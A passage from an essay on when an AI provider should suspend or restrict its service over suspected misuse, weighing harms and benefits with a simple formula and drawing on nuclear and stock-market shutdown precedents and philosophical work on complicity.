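A provider may have to decide before it knows whether there is a serious danger. Let *p* be the chance that there is, and *H* the harm per day if so. Compared with leaving the service running, a short suspension during the investigation is worthwhile when

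*p*(1 − *d*)*H* > *B*

If *H* is 1,000, *d* is 0.5 and *B* is 20, suspension is worthwhile when the chance of severe harm is above 4%. The provider should repeat the calculation as evidence comes in, and restore the service if the chance falls below that level.

If the provider can immediately apply a restriction that stops 90% of the preventable harm and loses 5% of the benefit, suspension is better only when the chance of severe harm is above 38%. With a restriction that stops 30% of the harm, that threshold drops to about 5%. Preparing good restrictions in advance can therefore prevent many unnecessary suspensions.

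The calculation is one way to apply the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action before anyone is certain. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026), which discusses the principle for research that people could use for good or harm, warns that too little precaution makes institutions complicit in avoidable harm and too much holds back research. It recommends stronger controls for greater risks, which is sensible but doesn't specify how strong the controls should be. A provider can use the formula to decide that, but only if it can estimate the chance of severe harm.

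### False alarms in nuclear plants and stock exchanges

If a provider suspends its service whenever the chance of severe harm is just over 4%, about 24 out of 25 suspensions will be false alarms. Other industries also accept false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues mention emergency shutdowns in nuclear power and finance as precedents for AI.

A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically when certain measurements, such as pressure, cross a set limit. A false alarm costs the operator electricity sales, but other power stations can usually supply its customers. Missing a real emergency could be disastrous, so shutting down on weak evidence makes sense. When the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes unless the trading day is almost over, and most investors can wait that long.

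A fallback and a short time limit make false alarms less harmful for an AI provider too, but false alarms can do damage beyond the lost service. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. It dropped the rule within a week, after two closures. Critics thought the rule had made the falls worse because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

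Companies that expect frequent suspensions might also move to open-weight models that no provider can monitor. If this adds another 20 units of loss to each suspension, the chance of severe harm needed to justify one rises from 4% to 8%. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that setting the threshold for action too high could be catastrophic.

The comparison with these industries has limits. A reactor's operators know what pressure is dangerous, while an AI provider has no single measurement of misuse. Displacement is also much less of a problem for reactors and stock markets, because shutting down a reactor doesn't cause an accident at another plant and a market-wide pause covers every US stock exchange.

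Finance also provides a case for a narrower measure. O'Brien and colleagues recall that faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour in 2012. An automatic limit on that firm's orders could have prevented most of the loss without stopping anyone else from trading.

### Harms that should not be traded for convenience

Under the formula, a provider could keep producing child abuse images if enough other people enjoyed the service, which is unacceptable. A provider that learns that a feature is producing such images should switch it off until the problem is fixed, however popular the feature is. It can then use the formula to choose among the remaining options, including suspending the rest of the service. No filter is perfect, so the duty to switch a feature off should cover only failures that the provider knows about or would find with reasonable testing.

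A related objection is that the victims and the people who benefit are different, so adding up many small benefits can hide how badly a few people suffer. If strangers use an AI service to put a woman's face into pornography, saving two million other people a few minutes at work does not lessen the harm to her.

One answer is to give severe harms extra weight. In the first example, if the provider counts harm from misuse double, a restriction has to stop 81% of the preventable harm to match suspension, up from 62%. But suspension can also cause severe harm, for example to a patient whose hospital loses a tool it needs. The provider should therefore base the extra weight on how severe the harm is, whether misuse or suspension causes it.

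### "If we don't, somebody else will"

The formula leaves out displaced harm because suspension would not prevent it. If every misuser would switch to another tool, *d* is 1 and, under the formula, the provider has no reason to stop. An arms dealer could use the same argument to justify selling weapons to a murderous army.

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, explains why this excuse is weak. Even if another dealer would have made the same sales, a dealer still has to justify the sales he makes himself. He could do so by showing that he sells weapons to prevent somebody else's sales, but almost no dealer sells them for that reason, and a fact that had nothing to do with why he made the sales can't justify them.

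Gardner applies the same reasoning to accomplices, people who contribute to someone else's wrong. Someone who lends a burglar tools has helped with the burglary even if the burglar could have got in without them. According to *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, some philosophers go further and think that a shopper who knowingly buys from a company that does wrong is complicit even if the purchase makes no difference.

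An AI provider is usually more like someone who lends out tools than an arms dealer, because the user commits the wrong. It also serves millions of people and does not know what most of them intend. But after release, it can learn more about how its product is used than someone who has lent out a crowbar. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, because they keep some control over their chatbots and can monitor how people use them. That claim seems too broad when a company could not reasonably have noticed the misuse, but it is much more convincing once the company knows about the misuse and can stop it.

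It still matters whether suspension would only move the misuse to another provider. MacAskill (2014), in a paper on choosing a career, argues that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference. It would be strange to cut off a hospital if the only effect on a criminal were a switch to a competitor's model. Gardner also accepts that preventing worse wrongs can justify taking part in one, if that is really the reason.

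A provider can allow for complicity by giving some weight to displaced harm, meaning harm that it helps to cause but that would happen anyway. Suppose *d* is 1, *M* is 100 and *B* is 20. The original formula gives suspension a net loss of 20. If the provider counts displaced harm at a fifth of its full weight, suspension breaks even. The right weight is a moral judgement, but it should be higher when the provider knows about the misuse and makes money from it.

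A provider that keeps running on the grounds that misusers would move to other services should have to show that it investigated where they would go. If it says it is keeping them on its service to protect victims, it should be able to show how it used what it learned about them, such as by warning the people they targeted. A provider that can't show this is probably staying open for profit.

### Numbers from an interested party

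A provider that wants to keep its service running can get that result from the formula by choosing a high *d*, a high *B* and an optimistic *e*. Such estimates are hard even for researchers with no product to protect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack and found that AI increased the estimated risk in seven, but it recommends against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

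The provider can still use the formula by trying a range of numbers to see whether the decision changes. Suppose *M* could be anywhere from 50 to 200 in the first example. The restriction that stops 90% of the preventable harm is better than suspension throughout that range, so the provider doesn't need a more exact figure. The restriction that stops 30% is better only if *M* is below about 54, so suspension is probably the right choice unless *M* is near the bottom of the range.

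Outsiders can check some of the numbers. Independent testers can measure *e*, and customers can report what they lost in earlier outages. *d* is harder to check, but a provider could ask competitors whether banned users later appeared on their services. The provider should publish its estimates after the incident so that others can compare them with what happened.

### Rare catastrophes

Very large harms can justify suspension even when they are very unlikely. Suppose someone estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that misuse of a model will cause 10 million units of harm. If half of that harm is preventable, suspension prevents an average of 500 units a day, 25 times the benefit of 20. But if the true chance is 1 in a million, suspension prevents only 5 units a day, and the service should stay on. Nobody can tell from experience which estimate is right, because even at the higher one, a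 catastrophe would happen only once every 27 years on average.

Providers shouldn't ignore such risks just because they are hard to estimate, but a temporary suspension is useful only if something will change before the service returns. If a provider has found a new jailbreak that might help people make a biological weapon, it could use a week's suspension to test whether the danger is real and block the technique. A week's suspension would not reduce a vague worry that someone might someday misuse the model. If that risk is too high, the provider needs better permanent safeguards or a shutdown.

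The provider should also consider unlikely disasters that a suspension could cause, because counting only those it might prevent makes suspension look safer than it is. During the suspension of Mythos 5, for example, an attacker could have exploited a flaw in critical infrastructure that defenders would otherwise have found and fixed.
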